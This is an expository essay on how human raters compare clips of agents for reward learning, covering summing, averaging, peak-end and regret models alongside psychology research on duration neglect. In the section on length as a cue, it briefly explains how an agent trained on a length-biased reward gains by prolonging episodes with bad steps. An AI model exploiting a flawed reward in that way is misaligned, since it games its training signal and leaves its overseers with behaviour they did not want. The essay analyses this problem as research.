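This model can fairly be criticized for explaining too much, because V can be chosen so freely. Comparing segments that end in the same state avoids the problem, since V then cancels. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with simulated raters on a grid of 25 cells. With three-step segments that ended in different states, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when values of V were larger and faster when the segments shared a final state. The learner recovered the same rewards from two raters with the same goal, even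 though one of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls.

A rater's expectations can still affect a comparison when both segments end in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy show that in tasks that never end, rewards measured relative to the long-run average the rater expects can account for the rater's choices. Two raters who agree about every step but differ in optimism can therefore lead the learner to infer rewards that differ by a constant. This difference matters if the agent is later used in a task where it can end the episode.

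### Length as a cue

Raters may also treat length as a sign of something they cannot see directly. A long answer suggests effort and seems likely to contain more information. A long recording of a walking robot suggests that it managed not to fall. The simplest version adds a bonus b for each unit of length to a judgement of quality q:

log-odds = (q₁ − q₂) + b(L₁ − L₂)

If the bonus b for each extra step is positive, raters favor the longer of two segments that are equally good or equally bad. The bonus has the same form as a constant added to every step's reward, so a model that sums rewards can fit it as one. For example, suppose b = 0.1 and raters prefer 10 good steps to 10 bad steps with log-odds 2. If the only pairs of unequal length compare 20 bad steps with 10 bad steps, the summing model fits the data perfectly with a reward of 0.1 for a bad step and 0.3 for a good one. An agent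 trained on these rewards gains by prolonging the episode even with bad steps, because each one adds 0.1.

But good refusals and good recordings of reaching a goal tend to be short. If b can be positive in one task and negative in another, the account seems to fit whatever raters do. It still makes the firm prediction that the effect of length should shrink when raters are given the information that length stands in for, such as whether the answer was correct or the robot stayed up. Raters who add up the value of the steps would have no reason to change in this way.

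### Doubts about summing, averaging and peak-end

Summing the rewards in a segment does not account for the state in which the agent ends up. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape reduces the second clip's return and the crash happens after the first clip ends, but few people would prefer the first clip.

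The summing model can be defended on the grounds that the step values it learns need not be rewards in the strict sense. Marklund and Van Roy note that the reward functions Christiano and colleagues learned seemed to include anticipated rewards, so a step towards the wall could receive a low score in advance. Knox and colleagues (2023) write regret and partial return as two cases of one formula, which adds up a value for each step. A summing model can therefore perfectly fit raters who judge by regret, even when the segments differ in length, so a good fit does not show that the raters were adding up reward.

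Under the averaging model, adding milder mistakes to a clip improves the robot's score, which violates temporal monotonicity. Someone who watches both clips side by side should notice that the longer one contains all the errors of the shorter one and more. Whether preferring the longer clip is irrational depends on the question raters are answering. If they want to know which robot walks better, each clip is a sample of a robot's walking, the mean is a natural estimate of its quality, and the milder mistakes are evidence that the robot is less bad than it first looked.

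Under sampling, length has a small effect of its own because a longer sample is stronger evidence. Suppose a rater starts with an expectation of 0 and gives it the weight of ten observed steps. The rater's estimate is 0.1 after good-10 and 0.13 after good-20. The corresponding estimates for bad clips are -0.1 and -0.13. The rater therefore slightly prefers the longer good clip and the shorter bad one, which looks like weak summing.

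Under the peak-end rule, one fall and five equally bad falls count the same if both clips end alike. That is implausible for a two-second clip, where anyone can count the falls, but easier to believe for a long software run, where a rater cannot keep every step in mind. A preference for good endings is weak evidence for the rule, since bootstrapped return predicts it too. *SP3O* gives the example of two agents at the same average distance from a goal, one approaching and one moving away. Raters would choose the approaching agent even if they remembered the whole clip.

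### What the accounts predict

The table shows which segment a rater would prefer under each account. Good steps are flawless and have positive reward, and bad steps are mistakes with negative reward. In the first two comparisons, quality is uniform and only length differs. In the last, the longer segment contains all the steps of the shorter one plus some milder bad steps. Bootstrapped return has two rows because its predictions depend on what the rater expects to happen after the segment ends.

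| Account | Longer or shorter good segment | Longer or shorter bad segment | Bad segment with or without milder bad steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | Longer | Shorter | Without |
| Averaging | Tie | Tie | With |
| Peak-end | Tie | Tie | With |
| Regret | Tie | Shorter | Without |
| Bootstrapped return, good behaviour expected next | Tie | Shorter | Without |
| Bootstrapped return, same behaviour expected to continue | Tie | Tie | With |
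| Length as a cue | Longer | Longer | With |

If a study uses only good segments, a tie rules out summing but does not show that raters neglect duration, because regret and both versions of bootstrapped return also predict a tie. If raters prefer the longer segment, they could be either summing or using length as a cue. Adding uniformly bad segments resolves both problems. Raters who neglect duration still call a tie, those who count mistakes choose the shorter segment, and those who use length as a cue choose the longer one.

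A rater who sees ties on both good and bad segments might be averaging, or might expect each robot to carry on as before. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can tell raters that each robot switches off when its clip ends. The future is then worth zero in every case, so the rater who expected the robot to carry on becomes a summing rater and prefers good-20 to good-10, while an averaging rater still sees a tie. The question also needs careful wording, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing only the question could move people's choices towards a chosen model, though the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

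A test to separate regret from bootstrapped return should use segments that start in different places and end in the same one. The last two moves and the last six moves of a perfect journey are one such pair. Neither segment contains a mistake, so regret predicts a tie. Bootstrapped return favours the two-move segment by the penalty for four moves, because it does not account for the longer segment starting further from the destination.

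Comparisons of complete runs are a poor way to tell whether people judge by summed reward or by regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the two models coincide when both runs start in the same state, end in the same state, and every action has a certain outcome. If a goal is worth 50 and each move costs 1, routes of 5 and 15 moves have returns of 45 and 35 and regrets of 0 and 10, so the shorter route is better by 10 under both models. It also has the higher mean reward, at 9 per step against 2.3, because the longer route divides the same goal reward over more steps. Only a peak-end rater would score the routes equally, since both have their best moment at the goal and end there.

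## Experiments in which people ignored duration

Fredrickson and Kahneman's experiments with film clips come close to comparing uniformly good and uniformly bad segments at two lengths, but the viewers reported their own feelings instead of judging an agent.

### Clips at one length and at three times that length

Fredrickson and Kahneman tested 20 plotless clips on ten people and kept 12 whose moment-by-moment ratings stayed within a narrow range. Six were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were aversive, such as a medical film of an amputation. The short version of each clip was roughly its first third. Pleasant clips lasted about 37 seconds in the short version and 111 seconds in the long one, and aversive clips lasted about 29 and 84 seconds.

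Thirty-two students watched all 12 clips, half of them in the short version and half in the long one. As they watched, they moved a sliding knob that lit up to seven green lights for good feelings or seven red lights for bad ones, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip they marked on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

The pleasant clips had a mean rating of 49.7 in the short version and 52.9 in the long one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The aversive clips had mean ratings of 55.2 and 65.3, a reliable difference but a small one given that the long versions were three times as long. The viewers had noticed the difference in length, and on average they guessed that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

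A mark on a line need not be proportional to total feeling, so even a viewer who added up their feelings might not give three times the rating to a clip three times as long. Correlations are better evidence against summing. Among the aversive clips, length correlated 0.41 with the worst feeling during the clip, 0.32 with the feeling in its last ten seconds and only 0.26 with the overall rating. If viewers were adding up their feelings, length should correlate more strongly with the overall rating than with the feeling at any single moment.

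Two pleasant films were rated lower in the long version than in the short one. The average rating was 30.4 instead of 33.5 for a film of a puppy, and 45.2 instead of 50.9 for a film of waves, although the knob stayed on the positive side throughout the waves and almost to the end of the puppy film. Fredrickson and Kahneman treat this as evidence against temporal monotonicity, since adding pleasant moments seems to have made the films less pleasant. But a different group of 16 viewers saw each version, and ratings varied between viewers by around 20 points, so differences of 3 and 6 points are weak evidence.

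### Why longer aversive clips rated worse

The knob readings may explain why length mattered only for the aversive clips. In all six, viewers felt worse at the end of the long version than at the end of the short one. The mean reading for the last ten seconds was −3.0 in the short versions and −4.0 in the long ones, on a scale that stops at −7. The pleasant clips had no common trend. Viewers felt better at the end of the long version of a flight over an African landscape (3.9 against 2.5 for the short version), but worse at the end of the long version of the waves (1.3 against 2.8). Fredrickson and Kahneman cite a maxim from a 1977 paper by Coombs and Avrunin, "good things satiate and bad things escalate", but only the second half held consistently in the film data.

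Twenty other people watched the long versions of the films. They reported that their feelings had worsened in 72 per cent of their answers about the aversive clips, but that the basic content had stayed the same in 83 per cent.

Because of escalation, even a viewer who averaged would rate longer aversive clips as worse. To remove this effect, Fredrickson and Kahneman calculated the partial correlation between ratings and clip length, controlling for the peak and end readings. They calculated it separately for each viewer, using the six clips of each kind, and then averaged over viewers. The average was 0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for aversive ones.

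If a viewer summed intensity over time for short and long clips at intensities of 3, 4 and 5, with the long clips lasting three times as long, the sums would be 3, 4 and 5 for the short clips and 9, 12 and 15 for the long ones. The partial correlation between sum and length would be about 0.98. The observed values are far lower.

These estimates are still imprecise, because a partial correlation based on six clips can take almost any value by chance. Averaging over 31 viewers (a technical fault spoiled one other viewer's readings) reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The reported test statistics imply standard errors of roughly 0.1, so a true average of 0.2 would also fit the data.

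Another difficulty is that controlling for the peak may remove part of any real effect of length along with the effect of escalation. A longer clip gives more opportunities for an extreme reading, so its peak can be higher than that of its first third but never lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman point out this problem and base their conclusion on the overall pattern instead of the partial correlations.

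Escalation would also be a problem for reward learning, even if raters counted every step. A reward function gives the same reward to the same step wherever it occurs, so it cannot represent a stumble that bothers a rater more because fifteen others came before it. A model that sums these rewards can only account for the extra irritation by lowering the reward for every stumble.

### Ranking the clips

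The second study is more relevant to preference labels because participants compared clips instead of rating each one on a scale. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed the same tapes to 96 other students and asked them to help choose clips for a future videotape. The students ranked eight aversive clips (the six test clips and two others) to make the tape as little unpleasant as possible for most people. They also ranked eight pleasant clips to make it as pleasant as possible.

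The students all ranked the clips at the end of the session, and this time nobody used the knob. Half of them had read the instructions before the first clip and could evaluate the clips as they watched. The others learned about the ranking only afterwards and had to rely on memory.

The table gives the results of both studies. Higher numbers mean more pleasant for the pleasant clips and more unpleasant for the aversive ones.

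| Clips and task | Short version | Long version | Mean correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, rated from 0 to 100 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 0.10 |
| Pleasant, ranked from 1 to 8, task known in advance | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.06 |
| Pleasant, ranked from 1 to 8, from memory | 4.4 | 4.9 | 0.11 |
| Aversive, rated from 0 to 100 | 55.2 | 65.3 | 0.26 |
| Aversive, ranked from 1 to 8, task known in advance | 4.3 | 5.3 | 0.24 |
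| Aversive, ranked from 1 to 8, from memory | 4.6 | 5.1 | 0.12 |

The question gave the students a good reason to count duration, because a clip three times as long puts three times as much unpleasant film on the tape. Judging by the knob readings from the first study, even the mildest long aversive clip contained more total unpleasantness than the worst short one. Students who added up the unpleasantness over time should therefore have ranked all the long aversive clips below all the short ones, with average ranks three to five places apart. The actual gap was one place for students who knew the task in advance and half a place for those who ranked from memory.

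A gap of one place means that students ranked a long aversive clip as worse than a short one roughly 65 times in 100, and a gap of half a place means roughly 57 times in 100, though the exact figures depend on where the other two clips came in the ranking. The preference is weak, but both gaps are statistically reliable, so Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, overstate the result when they describe the rankings as "entirely unaffected by duration". Escalation may explain the gaps, but this cannot be checked without knob readings from these students.

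Fredrickson and Kahneman expected length to matter less when people judged films from memory, because impatience for an unpleasant film to end should fade quickly, while people would still remember its images. For aversive clips, the correlation between length and judgment was half as large in the memory group, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. Fredrickson and Kahneman regard the memory group as the better guide to everyday life, where people rarely watch something with an evaluation in mind. The other group, in which length had the larger effect on judgments of aversive clips, is the better guide to comparisons of trajectory segments, because raters know their task before the clip starts and choose soon after it ends.

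Rankings from memory also differed from the ratings in the first study, mainly for the pleasant clips. The correlation between the two was 0.86 for the aversive clips but only 0.48 for the pleasant ones. The puppy and the penguins rose in the rankings, while the waves and the flight fell. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that students were ranking the idea of each film, since a puppy with a flower may be more appealing to think about than to watch. If so, the rankings would ignore length because the idea of a film has no duration, which is a simpler explanation than averaging.

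### Judging someone else's discomfort

In Varey and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, judges worked from a list of another person's discomfort ratings, much as raters of agents work from a recording. They could see the whole list, so they did not have to remember anything and could tell that some episodes were longer than others. The main difference is that they were told how bad each moment was, whereas someone watching a robot has to decide this for each step. The task therefore isolates the rule people use to combine moments, which is the part of human judgement that the summing model makes an assumption about.

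Liersch and McKenzie (2009) describe the design in detail in *Duration neglect by numbers*. Its main part consisted of 24 episodes, covering every combination of three durations (15, 25 and 35 minutes), four ranges of discomfort, and a rising or falling trend. Within each range, the mean, peak and end stayed the same at every duration, which controlled quality more exactly than the film clips could. For example, the rising series from 2 to 6 was 2-4-6 at 15 minutes and 2-3-4-5-6 at 25 minutes.

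If the judges had added up the moments of each episode, duration would have explained about 83 per cent of the variation in their judgements of these 24 episodes. In Varey and Kahneman's data, duration added only 3 per cent to what peak and end explained.

Liersch and McKenzie repeated the experiment with students in San Diego. They added 50-minute episodes so that the largest possible sum was 100, the top of the response scale. A student who added up the numbers would have given the core episodes average scores of 15, 25 and 35 as duration increased. The 75 students who saw lists of numbers gave averages of 45, 47 and 48, a statistically reliable but tiny increase.

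The replication, however, casts doubt on the peak-end rule. Liersch and McKenzie tested which rule best fitted each student's answers. Among the 37 who saw the original list format, a plain average of all the numbers fitted best for 59 per cent, the average of peak and end for 19 per cent, and the sum for 5 per cent, while no rule fitted the rest. This difference couldn't be seen in the group's mean answers, which correlated almost equally with the plain average (0.87) and the peak-end average (0.84). When Liersch and McKenzie left out the 19 per cent who judged by peak and end, the correlation with the plain average rose to 0.95 and the correlation with the peak-end average fell to 0.63.

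The same could happen with preference labels, which usually pool many raters' choices. A peak-end model could fit the pooled choices well even if most raters were averaging. Both rules ignore length, so duration neglect doesn't depend on which one is right. But the format of the record does matter. Duration counted for much more when Liersch and McKenzie showed the same numbers as bar charts.

### More cold water, with a milder ending

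The experiments described so far asked for ratings or rankings. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) gave people a direct choice between two episodes, one of which was the other plus some additional pain.

In one trial, thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Half did the short trial first. The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Their ratings were about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds, when the experience was still clearly unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and were asked which of the first two they would repeat.

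Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial. In a replication without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 did. The students mostly misremembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, but on average they knew it had lasted longer. Their choices correlated strongly with their judgements of overall discomfort (0.80) and only weakly with their judgements of duration (0.16).

The two trials correspond to a bad segment and the same segment with some milder bad steps added. Summing and regret both predict that people will choose the version without the added steps. Bootstrapped return can favour the longer version if the rater expects the final state to continue, but these students knew that each trial ended when they took their hand out. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of the students would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if someone had offered a dry towel. The preference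 for more pain seems to arise only when people compare the two episodes as wholes, which is also how raters compare segments.

### Neglecting length or preferring a better ending

In the cold-water experiment, the long trial both lasted longer and ended better than the short one, so choosing it does not prove duration neglect, although it is often taken as proof. Someone could take every second into account and still choose the long trial if they gave the ending enough weight.

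Suppose discomfort is 8 for the first 60 seconds, then averages 7 over the additional 30 and ends at 6. Total discomfort is 480 in the short trial and 690 in the long one, so the long trial is worse by 210, but its last moment is better by 2. A person who adds up all the discomfort and then counts the last moment another 105 times would be indifferent between the trials, and would choose the long one if the last moment counted for any more than that. This rule takes full account of duration. But it favors the long trial only if the last moment matters more than a whole trial's worth of ordinary seconds, and if the ending matters that much, length has little influence on the choice.

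The students who felt little or no relief provide a better test. Eleven of the 32 reported that their discomfort fell by a point or less as the water warmed, so for them the main difference between the trials was length. Six of them chose the short trial and five chose the long one. Of the 21 who felt a larger drop, 17 chose the long trial.

Neglect of length predicts an even split, whereas a summing rule predicts that all eleven would choose the short trial. But eleven people are too few to establish a tie. A split of six to five would also be compatible with a true preference of 80 per cent for the short trial. The eleven were also not a random group, since they differed from the other participants in how they had responded to the warming water. The experiment therefore provides considerably stronger evidence that endings have an effect than that length has none.

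How much weight people give the last moment may depend on whether they think it was the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Fredrickson in which pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Some believed they would not meet again, and their view of the whole relationship closely followed how they had felt in the last conversation. Others expected to continue on another day, and the last conversation did not influence their view in this way.

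That distinction matters for clips of agents, which often stop at an arbitrary point. A rater who sees the cut as an interruption may give the final steps no more weight than the others, but may give them much more if the robot has fallen or reached its goal. A dataset with both kinds of clip could therefore have an ending effect in only some of its comparisons.

### Colonoscopies

A colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, can take from a few minutes to more than an hour. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) used this natural variation in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*. Patients reported their pain every 60 seconds during the procedure and later rated the total pain. According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, these ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of peak pain and pain at the end, and 0.03 with duration.

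The physicians, who had watched the whole procedure, also rated each patient's discomfort. Like the patients' ratings, theirs followed the peak and the end and had little to do with duration. Their judgements of whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of only 0.05 with the length of the procedure. For 53 patients who gave no reports during the procedure, an observer estimated their pain every minute, and the peak and end of these estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings (0.71). The physicians are perhaps the people in these experiments most like raters of agents, because they watched someone else's episode and had to work out for themselves how bad each moment was.

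Nobody assigned the durations, so long and short procedures may have differed in other ways. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a later randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which is uncomfortable but less painful than the rest of the procedure. The patients did not know which group they were in.

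Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards, the extended group rated the whole procedure less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-centimetre line) and ranked it slightly better when comparing it with seven other unpleasant experiences. Over about the next five years, 53 per cent of the extended group returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the other group. That difference could be due to chance, though it became statistically significant after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

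The trial is good evidence that a milder ending improves the memory of an episode, but poor evidence that patients ignored added pain, because hardly any was added. Procedures averaged 27.6 minutes in the extended group and 26.8 in the other, with average pain of 3.5 and 3.7 respectively. Multiplying duration by average pain gives about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the other, so even patients who added up their pain over time would have had no reason to rate the extended procedure as worse.

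The variation between patients is better evidence about the effect of duration. Average pain and duration were uncorrelated, and each had a standard deviation of about half its mean, so they contributed about equally to differences in total pain. If patients had judged by the total, both should have predicted their ratings about equally well. But the correlation with ratings was 0.56 for average pain and 0.10 for duration. With this many patients, the duration effect is probably real, but it accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in ratings.

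### Pooling the studies

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from studies of how people judge past experiences. The peak-end measure correlated with the overall evaluation at 0.581 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). They describe the effect of duration as "essentially nil".

A pooled correlation near zero is weaker evidence that people ignore duration if many of the episodes were about equally long. Workdays, for example, vary little in length, so even people who summed their experience over time would show only a weak effect of duration. Experiments that deliberately varied length, and those in which it naturally varied widely, are stronger evidence, and they mostly found small effects rather than none.

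Alaybek and colleagues also found that the plain average of an experience predicted its evaluation about as well as the peak and end did. This agrees with Liersch and McKenzie's replication and with the randomised trial, in which average pain predicted patients' ratings better than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33). Fredrickson and Kahneman found that the average feeling during each film clip did not improve predictions based on the peak and end, but they had chosen the clips for their evenness, so the three measures could not have differed much.

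*Mental effort and discomfort* covers people doing a demanding mental task. Their average, peak and final ratings each helped predict how much effort and discomfort they remembered, but the total of their ratings did not. Evidence that people give special weight to the peak and the end is weaker for calmer experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study, with samples from three countries, of how people evaluate whole days. The average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, best predicted their evaluations, and people largely ignored how the day ended. Watching a simulated robot walk is more like an ordinary day than a colonoscopy, so if raters of agents neglect duration, they may well average all the steps they see.

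## Experiments in which duration counted

People who rate a past episode may leave out its duration because the question doesn't seem to ask for it. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein raised this possibility in a 2000 paper, *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* In ordinary conversation, someone asked "How painful was your colonoscopy?" describes the worst moment, and a listener who wants to know how long it took will ask. If people in experiments follow the same convention, their ratings reflect what they think the question means, and they may still care about duration when they choose between experiences.

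### Asking for a price

Kahneman wrote a critical comment on the paper, and Ariely and Loewenstein wrote a reply, but all three worried that two separate articles would exaggerate their differences. They therefore published a single *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000), which combines points of agreement with a signed debate.

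The four experiments shared one procedure. Each participant went through unpleasant sequences that varied in duration, starting intensity, average intensity, final intensity and slope, so that duration would not stand out as the subject of the study. Participants judged the sequences one at a time or compared each with a reference sequence, which they usually had to remember. In one experiment, they said how much money they would want in exchange for the pain.

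Duration had a robust effect on these prices. People setting a price are less likely to follow the conversational convention, because they have an obvious reason to charge more for longer discomfort. The participants also priced each sequence on its own, so no second sequence drew attention to its length. Ariely and Loewenstein concluded that conversational norms, together with norms about what to compare an episode with, cause at least some of the neglect. Kahneman accepted that such norms exist, but he did not think the data clearly showed that duration affects choices more reliably than ratings.

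### What the two sides accepted and disputed

Ariely and two colleagues agreed that people often ignore the duration of holidays, hospital stays and short films, but that duration may be the main thing people remember about a commute or labour pain. They also agreed that people who choose in advance and know the durations weigh them against other things, as in a choice between five days at sea in a first-class cabin and two weeks in tourist class. None of the three expected people to neglect duration completely once something draws attention to it, and all agreed that the cold-water choices do not by themselves demonstrate duration neglect.

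Kahneman disagreed with Ariely and Loewenstein about whether anyone had found complete duration neglect in choices. He pointed to the film study in which students ranked clips for a future videotape. Ariely and Loewenstein objected that the students may have thought average unpleasantness was more useful to report, since the researchers would decide how long each clip on the new tape should be. Kahneman called this reading strained, because the instructions said the tape would consist of clips the students had just seen, and the students did not know that other versions existed. His argument is stronger, although the rankings did show a small effect of length for the unpleasant clips.

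Kahneman's other evidence was an unpublished result from the colonoscopy study. About a month after the procedure, 89 patients said whether they would choose a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in future, and their answers had a correlation of 0.01 with the duration of their colonoscopy. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that only 17 per cent of the patients in the study had received no drugs, and that some had received a sedative that distorts the sense of time. Kahneman answered that a prompt every 60 seconds made it hard to lose track of time, and that the physicians, who had taken no drugs, ignored duration too. A more serious weakness is that the patients' choices had little to do with pain. Even peak and end pain explained less than 4 per cent of the variance in the choices, so they could hardly have shown an effect of duration.

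The deepest disagreement was about within-subject designs, in which the same person judges episodes of many lengths. Kahneman argued that this design makes people notice duration when they would otherwise overlook it, and leads them to infer that the experimenter expects it to matter. In life, he said, people usually evaluate events one at a time. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that people make trade-offs involving time every day, such as which route to take home and whether to cook or order food.

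For the labelling of clips, this objection favours Ariely and Loewenstein's design, because a rater who judges hundreds of clips of different lengths in one session is in a within-subject experiment. Kahneman held that such designs always produce a significant effect of duration, but a significant effect can be small. Schreiber and Kahneman (2000), who also had each person judge many unpleasant sounds, found a reliable effect that Ariely and Loewenstein describe as much weaker than their own. Liersch and McKenzie point out that Varey and Kahneman's judges largely neglected duration even though each saw episodes of different lengths.

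Ariely and Loewenstein also defended duration neglect as a sensible way to store an evaluation. Someone who remembered only a total score for an hour's massage would have to adjust for the hour before deciding about a twenty-minute one. It is easier to remember how good the massage felt from moment to moment and consider the new duration separately. A per-step reward function likewise scores each moment without fixing how many there are. If raters ignore length for this reason, their answers are close to what the reward function needs, and the error comes from modeling those answers as comparisons of summed reward.

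Ariely and Loewenstein argued that duration neglect should cause bad decisions only if people don't know how long a future experience will last, cannot control its length, and could have predicted it from the past. They thought this combination was rare. Kahneman was more concerned because he believed that people's feelings attach to a typical moment and will influence their choices unless something calls attention to duration.

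### Knowing whether a duration is long

*Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) proposes that people ignore the duration of something they judge in isolation because they usually have nothing to compare it with, so they cannot tell whether it is long or short. Familiarity gives them a standard. For example, most people know roughly how long a telephone rings before someone answers, so they can tell when it has rung for too long. In line with this, people ignored the length of an unfamiliar noise but took it into account when the experimenters labelled the noise as a telephone ringing. Because the sound was the same in both cases, a difference in unpleasantness is unlikely to explain the result.

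Yeung and Soman (2007), in *The Duration Heuristic*, added a price, which gave participants a standard of comparison. They asked 97 students in Singapore to rate the attractiveness of a fitness programme from 1 to 9. Both versions offered 30 minutes with a trainer and 30 minutes of practice. One version counted an hour in the sauna and rest area as part of a two-hour programme. The other was a one-hour programme with unlimited use of the same facilities afterwards, which made it slightly better.

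Students who read that the programme cost $40 preferred the two-hour version, rating it 6.44 against 4.73 for the one-hour version. Without a price, students leaned towards the one-hour version, rating it 5.76 against 5.08. Yeung and Soman explain that few people know what an hour of training is worth, but anyone can see that two hours for $40 is a better deal than one.

These students used length as a cue, which an experimenter could easily mistake for adding up the value of each minute. They were not adding, since the extra hour contained nothing that the other group didn't also get. Yeung and Soman expect the inference to mislead people when speed is the benefit, as when a customer is more impressed by a locksmith who takes longer to open the door.

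### Lists, bar charts and money

Liersch and McKenzie changed only how the discomfort ratings from Varey and Kahneman's experiment were displayed. They turned the lists of numbers into bar charts, with one bar for every five minutes. Each full chart had room for ten bars, so a 15-minute episode left seven spaces empty. For comparison, some students saw number lists that also had ten spaces.

In a second experiment, some students saw cropped charts that ended when the episode did. Half of these charts were wider for longer episodes, and the other half were stretched to the same width for every episode. The table shows how much the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose between 15-minute and 35-minute episodes. If a student had added up the numbers, their rating would have risen by 20. The figures for the full charts are approximate because they are derived from averages that include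 other groups.

| Display | Students | Rise in rating | Adding fits best | Averaging fits best | Peak and end fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number list | 37 | 3 (both lists) | 5% | 59% | 19% |
| Number list with ten spaces | 38 | 3 (both lists) | 8% | 29% | 58% |
| Full chart, first experiment | 38 | about 12 | 37% | 21% | 34% |
| Full chart, second experiment | 40 | about 11 | 33% | 28% | 38% |
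| Cropped chart, wider for longer episodes | 39 | 5 (both cropped charts) | 13% | 44% | 33% |
| Cropped chart, always the same width | 39 | 5 (both cropped charts) | 18% | 38% | 38% |

Duration affected ratings about four times as much with the full charts as with the lists, but the effect was still little more than half of what adding would produce. If the ratings are proportional to how bad an episode seemed, they correspond to the sum divided by length to the power 0.7 for the full charts and about 0.9 for the lists. A power of 1 would give a pure mean. Even with the full charts, the group was closer to averaging than to adding, because only about a third of the students added.

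Liersch and McKenzie explain the difference by a shortcut, which is to judge a chart by the share of its frame that is shaded. That share is proportional to the sum of the ratings on a full chart but to their mean on a cropped one, so students who judge by it will unintentionally count duration on full charts and ignore it on cropped ones. In a third experiment, 93 students made quick estimates and then said which kind was easier. They found averaging easier than adding, for both lists and charts, but estimating the shaded area about as easy as averaging.

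The cropped charts also test whether noticing length is enough to make duration count. These charts were wider for longer episodes, which made the difference in length obvious, yet duration affected the ratings no more than it did when every chart had the same width. The full charts did not work by making people calculate, since 89 per cent of the students with charts and 84 per cent of those with lists said after the first experiment that they had judged by eye.

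People seem to add up payments even without a chart. Langer, Sarin and Weber (2000), in *The Retrospective Evaluation of Payment Sequences*, had people choose between sequences of payments. When people did nothing to earn the payments, they mostly chose the sequence with the highest total. When the payments depended on effort and performance in strenuous tasks, their choices showed strong duration neglect and a weaker preference for good endings. The number of large losses also mattered, and people often passed over the sequence with the highest total.

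The passive payments and the lists of discomfort ratings were both series of numbers that required nothing of the judge, but people added the payments and averaged the ratings. This is probably because people can spend a sum of money, whereas a total of 19 discomfort points has no familiar meaning. The value of a robot's step is more like the discomfort points, which suggests that raters won't add step values just because they have no personal stake in what the agent does.

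Stating the duration plainly doesn't always make people use it either. In *The Hedonics of Debt*, Shin, Cohen and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments on whether people would accept a loan. People neglected the loan's duration and concentrated on the monthly payment, with extra weight on the last one, even though this was a choice about the future, where Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein expected known durations to count. A monthly payment is a rate, so they were judging the whole loan by the cost of a typical month.

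### Judging one option or two

Christopher Hsee's work on preference reversals is most directly relevant to raters who compare two clips. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein distinguish separate evaluation, in which people judge one option alone, from joint evaluation, in which they see several options together and can easily compare them. They explain reversals between the two by evaluability, meaning how easily people can tell whether an attribute's value is good or bad without a comparison. An attribute that is hard to evaluate alone counts for more when people see a second option.

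*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* observes that the attributes people can judge in isolation are often qualitative, while those that need a comparison are almost always quantities. Duration fits the second group well. A rater who sees a single clip can tell that the robot is limping, but not whether twelve seconds of limping is a lot. The paper adds that joint evaluation takes longer and leads people to reason more from quantities and less from feeling.

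In Hsee's original problem, people evaluate two job candidates, one with better grades and the other with more programming experience. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a recent replication, collected around 600 separate and 600 joint evaluations. When people judged each candidate alone, the evaluations differed by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.47, 95 per cent interval from 0.30 to 0.63). When they judged the candidates together, the difference disappeared (g = 0.05, from −0.12 to 0.21), but the preference did not reverse.

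Joint evaluation can also give a difference too much weight. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people often compare options when choosing but then experience only one, and so predict their enjoyment badly. A rater might likewise favour the clip with two more seconds of good walking because the difference is visible, although neither clip would have seemed short by itself.

### What carries over to pairs of clips

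None of these experiments used recordings of agents, so applying their results to clip labelling is an inference, and the evidence supports it better for some features of the task than for others.

Showing clips side by side should make length count for more than it did in most of the classic studies. How much more may depend on whether the clips play together or in turn. If they start together, the rater will clearly see the short one stop while the other is still running. If they play in turn, the rater compares the second clip with a memory of the first. This is closer to the cold-water experiment, in which most students chose the trial they knew was longer. Research on joint evaluation has mainly involved products and other options with attributes that people can compare at a glance, and raters may treat a video's running time differently.

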